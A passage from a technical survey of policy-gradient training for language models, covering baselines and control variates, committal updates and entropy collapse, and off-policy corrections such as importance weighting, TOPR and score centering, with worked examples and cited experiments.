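Batch size made a much larger difference. On the "amazing" task, GDC++ needed 1 million samples before half its texts included the word with a batch size of 256, and 4 million with a batch size of 2,048. GDC never reached half with a batch size of 256. A noisier estimator has to average more samples per step, so a low-variance one can take many small steps with the same samples.

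A rough calculation suggests that the baseline reduces variance more when more of the policy's texts have the required property. Suppose a fraction S of the texts have it, with the same relative probabilities as in the target distribution, and score lengths are unrelated to the weights. The normalised weights are then 1/S for texts with the property and 0 for the rest. Their mean square is 1/S without a baseline and 1/S − 1 with one, so the baseline removes a fraction S of the average squared update. That fraction is half if one text in two has the property, but only 0.01% if one in 10,000 does. The baseline also lets an update lower the probability of a sampled text, so lower variance may not fully explain the batch-size result.

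### Beyond a constant baseline

A baseline is one kind of control variate, a zero-mean quantity that an estimator includes to cancel noise. Geffner and Domke (2018) describe the general rule for scalars in *Using Large Ensembles of Control Variates for Variational Inference*. If X is a noisy estimate and C has mean zero, subtracting C times Cov(X, C)/Var(C) from X minimizes the variance. The variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between X and C, so a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance and a correlation of 0.3 removes 9%.

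Geffner and Domke combined many control variates. The best weights depend on unknown averages, which can be poorly estimated from a small batch, so they used a Bayesian method that shrinks the weights towards zero. In logistic regression problems, the combination converged better than any single control variate at every learning rate they tried.

The usual baseline proof does not directly cover self-normalised estimators, because each weight depends on the whole batch. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, averages the scores of only the K correct answers among N samples, where K is random. The average score of all N samples still has mean zero, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. A correct answer then has the coefficient 1/K − 1/N and a wrong one −1/N. With two correct answers out of eight, these are 0.375 and −0.125. The same subtraction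 works for the self-normalised weights v_i used with DPG. At π = p*, every v_i is 1/N, so subtracting 1/N makes every coefficient zero and again leaves no variance.

With a poor control variate, adding samples can make a gradient estimate noisier relative to the gradient itself. Daudel and colleagues study an objective that takes the logarithm of the average importance weight over N samples. It equals J/β when N = 1 and approaches the constant log Z as N grows, so its gradient shrinks, at a rate of 1/N. Two standard control variates replace a sample's weight with the arithmetic or geometric mean of the others, but the noise they leave shrinks only as 1/√N. With 100 times as many samples, the gradient is then ten times smaller relative to its noise.

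Replacing the weight with zero reverses this trend but leaves a little variance at the optimum. Daudel and colleagues designed control variates that remove that remaining variance. In a test with Gaussian distributions, the standard estimators stopped improving near the answer, while the estimators with control variates kept improving. The latter ended closer to the answer with N = 10 than with N = 100, so a higher signal-to-noise ratio did not guarantee a better final result.

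Language models allow another way to reduce variance, because they compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A simple KL estimate uses only the log-ratio of the sampled token. Suppose there are two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under the policy and 0.8 and 0.2 under the base model. The sampled log-ratio is either 0.118 or −0.693, and its average under the policy is 0.037. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses this average at each token, so the only remaining randomness is in which prefixes the model generates.

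Re and colleagues' general method assigns each prefix a provisional value, called a potential, and replaces each change in the potential with the change expected over all possible next tokens. If the potential equals the exact expected final result for each prefix, the estimate has no variance. That potential is as hard to compute as the value function for exact sampling, so they use approximations.

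Averaging over tokens can increase variance. Suppose the first token contributes +1 or −1 with equal probability and the second always cancels it, so the total is always zero. Replacing the first contribution with its average, 0, leaves only the second, and the variance rises from 0 to 1. Re and colleagues use a counterexample to correct an earlier claim that this kind of KL estimate always has lower variance than plain sampling. They also show how to mix the two estimates so that the best mixture never has higher variance than plain sampling.

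In experiments, token averaging reduced the variance of every loss and divergence tested. In the best case, the reduction matched that from using 17 times more samples. Token averaging also lowered gradient variance in every comparison, by up to 89%. In reward training, using it for the KL term would reduce the noise from the KL penalty but not the noise from the reward.

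## Committal updates

An update can make the output the policy has just produced more or less likely, and the estimator's variance does not indicate which. The direction matters because the policy generates its own training data, so each update changes what it samples next.

In the three-output example, the variance is a parabola in the baseline b with its minimum at b = 0.700, so baselines of −0.3 and 1.7, which are equally far from the minimum, give the same variance, 0.710. They also give the same expected update. But every draw makes the sampled output more likely with b = −0.3, where the coefficients for A, B and C are 0.3, 0.993 and 1.686, and less likely with b = 1.7, where they are −1.7, −1.007 and −0.314.

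In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call updates with a low baseline committal. A few early draws of a mediocre output raise its probability, so the policy draws it more often and raises its probability further. A high baseline makes updates non-committal. The policy keeps moving away from whatever it has just produced, so it settles more slowly but continues to sample alternatives.

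### Experiments with equal variance

Chung and colleagues tested this on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. Choosing an arm corresponds to generating an output. Their main example has three arms with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The initial logits were 0, 3 and 5, so the best arm started with a probability of 0.6% and the worst with 87.6%.

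They trained the policy with the natural policy gradient, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. When each arm has its own logit, drawing arm x adds α·(r(x) − b)/π(x) to that arm's logit, where α is the step size, and leaves the other logits unchanged. Dividing by π(x) makes the update a hundred times larger for an arm with a probability of 1%.

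Each run used b*, b* + 1/2 or b* − 1/2 as its baseline, where b* is the minimum-variance baseline for the current policy, recomputed at every step. With b* + 1/2, all 15 runs reached the best arm and stayed close to the path of the exact gradient. With b* − 1/2, the policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on the arm worth 0.7. Some runs with b* also settled on that arm. A larger set of 40 runs showed the same pattern, and fewer runs failed when the starting policy was less lopsided. From a uniform start, b* did very well, but b* − 1/2 still failed in some runs.

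The mean reward was also a reliable but slow baseline. Chung and colleagues explain that it tends to lie above b* later in training. As good outputs become common, their score vectors get shorter, so they get less weight in b*. In the three-output example without a KL penalty, the mean starts at 0.485, below b* at 0.700. Once the policy reaches (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the mean is 1.178 and b* is 0.493.

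Their multi-step test was a 10 × 10 grid divided into four rooms. The agent started in one room, with goals giving rewards of 0.6 and 0.3 in the two adjacent rooms and a goal giving a reward of 1 in the farthest. Lower baselines again made the policy deterministic sooner. With a baseline of b* − 1, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines produced larger returns and more varied behaviour, but the policy did not fully converge to the best route.

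### How a policy gets stuck

In a two-armed bandit with rewards 1 and 0, a policy with one parameter θ draws the good arm with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). With a baseline of −1 and step size α, the natural gradient raises θ by 2α/p after a good draw and lowers it by α/(1 − p) after a bad one. The average change is always +α, towards the good arm. Yet in 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs settled on the bad arm, in order from the smallest step size to the largest. Runs with larger steps also settled faster.

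Every bad draw lowers θ by at least α, so a streak of bad draws shrinks p exponentially. With α = 0.5 and an even start, p falls from 0.5 to 0.27, 0.16 and 0.09 after one, two and three bad draws. The probability of another bad draw rises so quickly that the streak may never end. About 24% of runs with these settings never draw the good arm. The average θ still rises because the other runs raise it enough to outweigh these failures.

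Chung and colleagues prove that this failure has positive probability for every negative baseline and every positive step size. They also study baselines of the form b* + ε in the same problem, where the variance, ε²/(p(1−p)), does not depend on the sign of ε. The policy can converge to the bad arm when ε is below −1, and it converges to the good arm in probability when ε is between −1 and 1. For ε of 1 or more, they prove only that the policy gets arbitrarily close to the good arm at some point, not that it stays there.

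With three arms, even the minimum-variance baseline b* can fail. From a uniform policy, b* is about 0.57, below the second arm's reward of 0.7, so drawing that arm raises its probability. If the policy keeps drawing it, b* falls towards 0.5, the average of the other two rewards, so the coefficient stays positive and the policy may draw the second arm forever. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 has higher variance, but every draw raises the best arm's probability, and the policy converges to that arm with probability one.

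Choosing such a baseline usually requires knowing the two highest rewards. Rewards of zero or one are an exception, because any baseline strictly between zero and one pushes towards correct answers and away from wrong ones. With these rewards, a group-mean baseline cannot reinforce a wrong answer, but it can still reinforce one correct answer at the expense of another.

### The committal rate

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the committal rate, which measures how quickly an algorithm commits to an output. Suppose the policy happens to draw the same output x at every step. The committal rate is the largest exponent k for which the combined probability of all other outputs shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^k, where t is the number of draws.

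A rate of 1 is the threshold. The chance of drawing x forever is the product of its probabilities at every step, and this product is positive exactly when the probabilities of drawing something else have a finite sum. That sum is infinite if the other outputs' combined probability shrinks like 1/t, so one of them eventually appears. With a faster decline such as 1/t^1.1, the sum is finite and the policy may never draw anything else.

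| Method | Probability of other outputs after t draws of x | Committal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient, no baseline, positive rewards | Shrinks exponentially | Infinite |
| Natural gradient, mean reward as baseline | About 1/t | 1 |
| Plain policy gradient, fixed positive coefficient | About 1/t | 1 |

Mei, Chung and others used this idea in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) to explain why the mean reward is a good baseline. As the probability of x approaches 1, the mean approaches r(x), so the coefficient for x shrinks along with the probability of all other outputs. The logit of x then grows only like log t, and the policy keeps sampling other outputs. Better outputs raise the mean, and once the mean exceeds r(x), each draw of x lowers the probability of x.

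The variance of the natural gradient is unbounded with or without this baseline, because it contains terms divided by π(x). Variance reduction therefore cannot explain why the baseline ensures convergence. The paper proves that the expected shortfall in reward shrinks like 1/t. The proof uses the true mean reward, which a real system would have to estimate.

The guarantee can take a long time to have any effect. In one simulation with 20 outputs, the best output had an average reward of about 0.97 and the second best about 0.95. Individual rewards were very noisy, and the policy started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best output. It stayed near that output for about eight million steps before moving to the best.

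Mei and colleagues prove a trade-off for algorithms that learn only from their own samples, without outside information about which output is best. Such an algorithm can converge to the best output with probability one, but then no faster than 1/t. If it can converge faster, it has a nonzero chance of failing to converge to the best output. The proofs assume that each output's reward is fixed and observed without noise.

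As a baseline for the penalised reward, log Z would be a stronger safeguard than the mean. Suppose every reward in the three-output example is 10 higher and the policy samples A almost every time. Without a baseline, A's coefficient is about 9.3, so each draw reinforces it. With the mean penalised reward as the baseline, the coefficient is about zero. With log Z as the baseline, which is now 10.642, the coefficient is −1.335, so each draw of A lowers its probability even if the policy never samples anything else. A learned Z_φ does not give the same protection, because fitting it to the policy's own samples pulls log Z_φ towards the mean penalised reward.

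### Two outputs and no reward signal

To isolate the effect of a zero-mean term, suppose there are two outputs and every draw has the same coefficient c. The reward then gives no reason to prefer either output. Let p be the probability of the first output, and let z be its logit minus the other's, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). With a plain gradient step of size η, drawing the first output changes z by 2ηc(1−p), and drawing the second changes it by −2ηcp. The average change is

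p·2ηc(1−p) − (1−p)·2ηcp = 0.

The mean of the logit gap z stays constant throughout training, but individual runs spread apart because each step adds 4η²c²p(1−p) to the variance of z.

This spreading affects the policy's entropy, H = −p·log p − (1−p)·log(1−p), which is highest when the outputs are equally likely and zero when one is certain. Its first two derivatives are

dH/dz = −z·p(1−p)

d²H/dz² = p(1−p)·(z·tanh(z/2) − 1).

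The slope contributes nothing to the expected change in entropy, because the average change in z is zero. For small steps, this leaves half the curvature times the variance:

E[ΔH] ≈ 2η²c²·p²(1−p)²·(z·tanh(z/2) − 1).

The coefficient appears only as c², so its sign has no effect on the expected change in entropy at this order. The direction of the change depends on the sign of z·tanh(z/2) − 1, which is negative when the likelier output has a probability below about 82.4% (|z| ≈ 1.543) and positive above that. The noise therefore lowers the policy's expected entropy below this threshold and slightly raises it above.

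The sign of c determines how a typical run behaves. The table gives the exact entropy after one step with ηc = ±0.5, which is large enough to make the changes visible.

| Likelier output's probability | ηc | Entropy before | After drawing the likelier output | After drawing the other | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.5 | 0.673 | 0.618 | 0.688 | 0.646 |
| 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.673 | 0.693 | 0.581 | 0.648 |
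| 0.9 | +0.5 | 0.325 | 0.306 | 0.520 | 0.327 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.325 | 0.345 | 0.178 | 0.328 |

When the likelier output has probability 0.9 and c is positive, nine draws in ten make that output slightly more likely and lower the entropy, while the tenth makes it much less likely. When c is negative, entropy usually rises a little and occasionally falls a lot. The average changes in entropy are almost the same for both signs, but someone watching a single short run would probably conclude that a positive c lowers entropy and a negative c raises it.

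Entropy still collapses in the long run, even though the formula predicts a small expected rise above 82.4%. Steps vary less when the policy is nearly certain, so it tends to stay there. The time needed to move z by a fixed amount grows roughly like exp(|z|). In the limit of small steps, the policy keeps switching which output it favors, so neither has a lasting advantage. But it spends an ever larger share of its time close to certainty, and its expected entropy tends to zero.

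For a learning rate η, T steps and N samples per step, ηT roughly measures total learning. If ηT is fixed, the accumulated variance is proportional to ηc²/N. Halving the learning rate and training for twice as many steps therefore halves the variance, while the expected gradient moves the policy about as far as before.

### Weights that are always positive

The forward-KL estimator DPG weights each score by p*(x)/π(x), which is never negative. Without a baseline, every draw makes the sampled output more likely, even if the policy already produces it too often. At π = p*, all the weights are 1, so a single update is the same as in the two-output calculation with c = 1.

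DPG has a fixed target, p*, so the expected update moves the policy back toward it and the noise does not accumulate indefinitely. Subtracting a baseline of 1 removes the noise when the policy equals p* and makes the coefficient negative for any output that the policy produces more often than p* does.

Self-normalised weights have a weaker restoring force when batches are small, because a batch of identical outputs reinforces that output whatever its reward. Two draws from the three-output base model match 38% of the time, and matches become more common as the policy narrows. Subtracting 1/N from each weight makes the update from such a batch zero.

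Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, connect this noise to entropy collapse. They compare two ways to train a student model from a teacher. Forward-KL training uses the teacher's samples, while reverse-KL training scores the student's own samples by the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. When the models match, every reverse-KL update is zero, but forward-KL updates have a covariance equal to the Fisher information matrix divided by the number of samples.

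When the current policy replaces the fixed teacher, the model repeatedly trains on its own latest outputs. This is the same as giving every output a reward of 1 and using no baseline. The expected parameter change is zero at every step, but nothing pulls the policy back after a random change. Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy then falls, provided entropy is concave in the parameters along every possible update.

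With two outputs, that condition fails once one output's probability exceeds 82.4%. Language models often assign a higher probability than this to a single next token, so the theorem alone does not establish a steady decline throughout training. The tendency to stay near certainty can still cause a long-run collapse, at least with two outputs.

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its own answers to school mathematics problems. Entropy fell over time when every answer had a reward of 1. It also fell when every answer had a reward of −1, although most of those updates should raise entropy by penalising common answers. The runs with negative rewards had rare but large drops in entropy, as the two-output calculation predicts. All of these experiments used a single random seed.

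They also found that entropy fell less in ordinary reinforcement learning when the algorithm subtracted a baseline, while final reward on the training set was similar. This is consistent with their explanation, but subtracting a baseline also changes the signs of coefficients, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether entropy fell less because of lower variance or because of less committal updates.

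### Entropy in language-model training

Entropy often falls when developers train language models with automatically checked rewards. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) tracked entropy for GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and LOOP, an algorithm that combines PPO's loss with leave-one-out baselines. Runs that kept more entropy throughout training generally had higher test accuracy. With Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, algorithms that lost entropy early performed much worse. Entropy differences that appeared only in the last few steps had little effect.

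Entropy can fall because of the expected gradient as well as random noise. Petrenko and colleagues show that, to first order in the step size, entropy falls when the policy already prefers the outputs with above-average rewards. A model that is usually right when it is confident will therefore lose entropy as it learns, even if its gradients contain no noise. They also explain why leave-one-out training on fresh samples usually keeps more entropy than PPO-style methods but can still lose a meaningful amount. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) measures entropy changes token by token and finds that updates that lower entropy consistently outweigh those that raise it.

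Some of this decline is harmless. Huang and colleagues split a policy's total entropy into the uncertainty about whether an answer will be correct, the entropy among correct answers and the entropy among wrong ones. In their measurements, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. If wrong answers have an entropy of 60 and correct ones 20, raising accuracy from 30% to 70% lowers the weighted average from 48 to 32, even if the correct answers remain as varied as before.

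Losing distinct correct solutions is more serious. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy on a single attempt rose steadily, but the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. The trained model also gave lower probability to correct solutions that the base model had produced.

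They attribute this to the model learning from its own samples, which reinforces solutions it already finds likely and gives it little to learn from on problems it rarely solves. Updates on easier problems also lowered the probability of correct solutions to other problems. This resembles committal behaviour, but part of it can occur without sampling noise. Suppose a policy writes two correct answers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. With one logit per answer, the expected policy gradient raises the logits of the correct answers by 0.20 and 0.05 per unit of learning rate, so the more common correct answer becomes more likely relative to the other even though their rewards are equal.

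*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that entropy falls under random rewards across many model families, and attributes the fall to the clipping of probability ratios in PPO-style methods. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also identifies the clipping threshold as a factor, along with off-policy updates and the diversity of the training data. If clipping causes the fall, random rewards do not isolate the noise, even though they contain nothing to learn.

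Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding log-probabilities to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, inflates the measured probability ratios on average. Increases in a token's probability then reach the upper clipping limit too early, while decreases reach the lower limit too late. This holds back unlikely tokens that the reward favours and lowers entropy. An experiment with random rewards therefore has to remove clipping and off-policy samples before accumulated gradient noise becomes the likely explanation for falling entropy.

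Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, came close to such a test with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. They shifted the coefficients by constants and measured how fast entropy changed, making one update per batch of 128 answers with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. When the samples came exactly from the policy, the shifts had no detectable effect on the rate of entropy change over 15 steps, but they had an effect when sampling excluded unlikely tokens, which makes the samples off-policy. The on-policy result agrees with the two-output calculation, in which a constant affects entropy only through the square of the step size. Fifteen steps are too few to rule out slow accumulation, but any effect of the baseline was too small to explain a rapid collapse.

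### Beyond bandits and natural gradients

The main objection to applying these results to language models is that the proofs of failure concern bandits and unusually aggressive updates. For the plain policy gradient, Chung and colleagues prove that a two-armed policy converges to the better arm with any baseline, provided the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Mei and colleagues extend convergence in probability to any number of outputs with positive, noiseless rewards. They find that the natural gradient and a method that rescales every gradient to the same length, both of which are faster, can fail.

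Plain gradients are safer because the steps shrink as the policy becomes certain. If the policy keeps drawing the same output, the other outputs' combined probability falls only like 1/t, so another output eventually appears. But the wait can be long when the step size η and coefficient c are large. If the policy starts from even odds with ηc = 2.5, there is about a 7.5% chance that the first million draws are all the same output. With ηc = 0.25, that chance is negligible.

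The experiments also show that eventual convergence can be too slow to help. Chung and colleagues repeated the three-armed test with plain gradients from a uniform start. Some runs with b* − 1/2 did not reach the best arm in the time allowed, while all runs with the other baselines did. When the two worse arms each started at 48.7% probability, a few runs with b* also failed to reach the best arm in time.

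The evidence from multi-step problems is mixed. When Chung and colleagues used plain gradients and exact action values in the four-room grid, adding a constant to b* or subtracting it made little difference. Scaling the constant to the size of the coefficients restored the difference in entropy, but the higher-entropy policies then earned less reward. In a separate test with the total return of each episode and a fixed baseline, policies trained with lower baselines again became deterministic sooner and were more likely to get stuck. A non-committal baseline therefore preserves variety more reliably than it improves reward.

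Language-model training does not exactly match the assumptions of either group of theorems. Mei and colleagues note that researchers often interpret PPO as a form of natural gradient. The widely used optimiser Adam also rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, which can keep steps large as the gradients shrink. The proofs of failure do not cover PPO or Adam exactly, and large batches and small learning rates reduce the noise in both. A low baseline therefore seems unlikely to make a well-tuned run with a group-mean baseline collapse completely onto a wrong answer.

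A gradual loss of variety among equally good answers is more plausible. Without a KL penalty, maximizing the reward does not require restoring a correct answer that has become rare. If all the answers are correct and there is no baseline, every coefficient is 1 and the policy keeps drifting among the answers. Subtracting the group mean makes these coefficients zero and stops the drift, but does not bring back answers that became rare earlier in training. A KL penalty can restore them, because p* keeps correct answers in their original proportions.

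## When samples come from another distribution

A constant baseline leaves the expected update unchanged only when the policy generates its own training data. Let μ be the distribution that the samples actually come from, and treat it as fixed during differentiation. The gradient of the forward KL has the same form for any such distribution as it does for p*, so

E_μ[∇log π(x)] = −∇KL(μ‖π).

The average score is therefore a step towards imitating the sampler. For a coefficient a(x) and a constant baseline b, the expected update is

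E_μ[(a(x) − b)·∇log π(x)] = E_μ[a(x)·∇log π(x)] + b·∇KL(μ‖π).

Training moves in the direction of this update, so a positive b pushes the policy away from the sampler and a negative b pulls it closer. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* as part of a wider decomposition of the loss. Adding 1 to every reward has the same effect as setting b = −1, so the reward's zero point now matters.

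Suppose the policy in the three-output example has reached p*, about (0.263, 0.316, 0.421), but the samples still come from the base model, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The coefficient is the reward minus b, without a KL penalty. The table gives the expected update to each logit.

| Samples and baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, b = −1 | 0.109 | 0.039 | −0.148 |
| Base model, b = 0 | −0.128 | 0.055 | 0.073 |
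| Base model, b = 0.485 (its mean reward) | −0.243 | 0.062 | 0.180 |
| Base model, b = 1 | −0.365 | 0.071 | 0.294 |
| Current policy, any b | −0.211 | −0.035 | 0.246 |

With b = −1, the update raises the logit of A, the worst output, and lowers the logit of C, the best, because the base model produces A more often and C less often than the current policy does.

If the sampler never changes and every coefficient is positive, training converges to a policy proportional to μ(x)·(r(x) − b). For b = −1 that policy is (0.337, 0.342, 0.321), and for b = −10 it is (0.477, 0.306, 0.217), which is close to the sampler.

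A baseline above some of the rewards causes a different problem. Le Roux and colleagues point out that the loss then has no lower bound, because training can keep reducing the log-probability of a bad output forever. A fixed sampler keeps supplying that output even after the model has made it rare, whereas on-policy sampling stops producing it.

Even using the sampler's mean reward b as the baseline can lead to the wrong answer. If each output has its own logit, the expected update to a logit is μ(x)·(r(x) − b), which does not depend on the policy. The logits therefore move apart at a constant rate until the policy always gives the output with the largest expected update. With samples from the base model, that output is C. But if the sampler's probabilities are (0.5, 0.45, 0.05), B's logit rises by 0.140 per unit of learning rate and C's by 0.050, so the policy ends up always giving B, the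 second-best output. Reducing the variance would not help, because these are already the exact expected updates.

### Why samples are off-policy

Most off-policy samples are a side effect of making training efficient. Generating text is slow, so developers take several gradient steps on each batch, or run generation and training at the same time. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) note that some coding tasks finish in minutes and others take days. A single batch, or even a single output, can then contain text from several versions of the policy.

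The samples can be off-policy even when the parameters are up to date. Developers usually generate text with inference software designed for speed and compute gradients with separate training software. The two may use different numerical precision or have different bugs. They may also add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In one 4-bit format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. Software that always adds in the same order avoids this problem, but takes a lot of engineering to build and uses the processors less efficiently.

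Developers sometimes choose another sampler on purpose, for example to reuse stored correct answers, learn from human demonstrations, or study outputs that the policy rarely produces.

### Importance weights and the corrected baseline

Multiplying each sample's update by π(x)/μ(x) restores the zero-mean property:

E_μ[(π(x)/μ(x))·b·∇log π(x)] = b·E_π[∇log π(x)] = 0.

Importance weighting requires μ to give positive probability to every output that π can produce. The same weight must apply to the reward, the baseline, and any KL penalty estimated from old samples.

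The distributional policy gradient (DPG) shows what goes wrong if only the reward term has the correct weight. With samples from μ, its unnormalised coefficient is π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/μ(x), which equals Z·p*(x)/μ(x). The corrected baseline is Z·π(x)/μ(x), and subtracting it gives

Z·(p*(x) − π(x))/μ(x).

The coefficient's sign depends only on whether the policy produces x too rarely or too often, regardless of which sampler supplied x. It is zero for every sample when π = p*. Subtracting plain Z instead would give an expected logit update of Z·(p* − μ). With samples from the base model, this update is (−0.45, 0.03, 0.42) even when the policy already equals p*, so training would move the policy past the target. GDC++ avoids this by using the corrected baseline.

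The drawback is that variance grows exponentially with output length, as it does for DPG's weights. If the token ratios are independent and each has a variance of 0.01, the average squared weight for a 1,000-token output is about 21,000.

A KL penalty can remove the need for importance weights. If the baseline b is log Z, every sample's update is zero at p*, whichever distribution the sample came from. The off-policy squared losses rely on this. If b = 0 and the samples come from the base model, the expected update at p* is (0.152, −0.010, −0.142), which moves the policy back towards the base model.

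Cao and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of policy-gradient updates, there are only two ways to keep the optimal policy stationary. The update can use whole-output importance weights, or it can combine a KL penalty with a baseline that equals log Z at the optimum (β·log Z in units of reward). The group mean of the penalised reward is one such baseline. The result requires an environment that responds deterministically. If the policy calls a search engine with unpredictable results, for example, the penalised reward is generally not constant at the optimum.

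Many systems use a separate ratio for each token and limit its size. Truncated importance sampling caps the ratio, often at 2, and masked importance sampling ignores tokens whose ratio is outside a chosen range. These limits reduce variance but break the zero-mean property again. In the example with the policy at p* and samples from the base model, a constant reward of 1 produces an expected update of (0.062, 0.059, −0.121) when the weights are capped at 1. *Off-Policy RL* (2025), a blog post, also observes that shifting the reward changes the expected gradient once clipping takes effect.

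### Asymmetric and tapered REINFORCE

When training is off-policy, the baseline affects what the policy learns, so developers can choose it to shape that learning. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study an update with no importance weights and a coefficient of r − V, where V is an adjustable baseline. Lowering V puts more emphasis on high-reward samples, and raising it penalises low-reward samples more. If half the answers in a group are correct, using the group mean as the baseline gives coefficients of 0.5 for correct answers and −0.5 for incorrect ones, while a baseline 0.1 lower gives 0.6 and −0.4. They tested the method on a bandit problem with random rewards and on language models trained for reasoning.

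*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets REINFORCE with a lower baseline as ordinary REINFORCE plus a term that imitates answers from an older version of the policy. Cao and colleagues explain that when the training data are a limited, fixed set of answers, this imitation can help by discouraging the policy from favouring outputs that look good only because the data contain so few of them.

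Their error bounds depend on the baseline. With the group mean as the baseline, the data must cover the outputs of every policy under consideration. With a slightly lower baseline, the method can perform nearly as well as any single policy whose outputs the data cover well. The gap between this baseline and the group mean shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, so the bias it introduces at the optimum disappears as the data grow. This analysis requires a KL penalty, whereas Arnal and colleagues mainly studied the method without one.

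Le Roux and colleagues instead treat positive and negative rewards differently. Their method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), reduces the weight of a bad answer as the policy becomes less likely to produce it. The table compares its simplest version with other methods.

| Method | Weight for a positive reward | Weight for a negative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 0 |
| Uncorrected REINFORCE | 1 | 1 |
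| Importance sampling | π/μ | π/μ |
| Truncated importance sampling | π/μ, at most 1 | π/μ, at most 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | π/μ, at most 1 |

Suppose the policy is 100 times less likely than the sampler to produce a particular answer. If the answer is correct, importance sampling reduces its weight to 0.01, which slows learning when the policy has the most to learn. TOPR instead gives it a weight of 1. If the answer is wrong, TOPR gives it a weight of 0.01, which weakens the update that lowers its probability and keeps the loss bounded.

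TOPR does not follow the gradient of expected reward, but its updates can still lead to a sensible policy. Suppose the rewards are 1 and −1 and all samples come from the base model. The expected update is zero when the policy gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as in the base model. This policy is also the limit of p* as β goes to zero, and TOPR reaches it without a KL penalty. If the samples come from another distribution, the correct answers keep their relative proportions from that distribution instead.

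Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As training became more off-policy, uncorrected REINFORCE lost a lot of accuracy and PPO stopped improving. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, did better but remained well below TOPR. With several rounds of training and careful data selection, 8B models matched a 70B model's performance. The baseline still mattered because it determines which answers count as positive. They conclude that the mean reward alone is not enough to choose the baseline well.

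### Score centering

A baseline changes the coefficient. Marek and Ryabinin instead change the score. After a given prefix (the text so far), let q(v) be the sampler's probability for the next token v, and let s_v be that token's score under the policy. The average score is s̄ = Σ_v q(v)·s_v, and the expected update at this prefix is

E_q[R·s_v] = E_q[R]·s̄ + Cov_q(R, s_v),

where R is the final reward and Cov denotes covariance. The first term, which they call drift, moves the policy towards the sampler in proportion to the average reward. It contains no information about which tokens led to better results. Score centering removes it by using R·(s_v − s̄) as the update. When the sampler matches the policy, s̄ is zero and nothing changes.

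Drift is much less of a problem when the sampler is fixed, because imitating it moves the policy towards a single, unchanging distribution. In online training, however, the sampler is a slightly distorted copy of the policy. Each step moves the policy towards this copy, and the system then copies the new parameters into the sampler with the same distortion, so a small error can accumulate over many steps.

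Marek and Ryabinin tested this explanation by training Qwen3-1.7B on arithmetic puzzles while slightly altering the sampler's parameters. With a fixed sampler, training was stable only when the rewards were 1 and 0. With a sampler that followed the policy, training was least stable with these rewards and most stable with group-centred rewards.

Subtracting the group mean reduces drift but does not eliminate it, because the centered rewards average to zero over complete outputs but not after every prefix. The expected coefficient is positive after a good start and negative after a mistake. A baseline equal to the expected reward after each prefix would cancel the drift on average, but it would require a learned value model. Score centering achieves the same expected update without one.

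Han and Hu determine when score centering has an effect beyond that of subtracting the group mean reward, if the importance weights are capped. With a single weight for the whole output, it has no further effect, because it subtracts the same vector from every score and the centered rewards in the group sum to zero. With a separate weight for each token, the sum of the average scores along an output varies between outputs. Subtracting the group mean then leaves an extra term, the covariance between the reward and this sum, which score centering removes. This result is purely theoretical. With score centering, adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the expected update, but a capped estimator can still be biased because the covariance is measured under the sampler.

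Exact score centering needs the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. For 1,024 outputs of 32,000 tokens each, storing these would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and approximate the rest with the policy's probabilities, rescaled to the right total. In their tests, this worked as well as exact centering and added less than 1% to training time.

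The largest experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics, with increasingly coarse number formats in the sampler. With a mild 8-bit format, the uncorrected policy gradient was stable and reached 58% training accuracy. When the sampler stored its working memory in a 4-bit floating-point format, the uncorrected policy gradient collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and truncated importance sampling 51%. In the harshest setting, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance sampling 12%, and every other method less than 5%.

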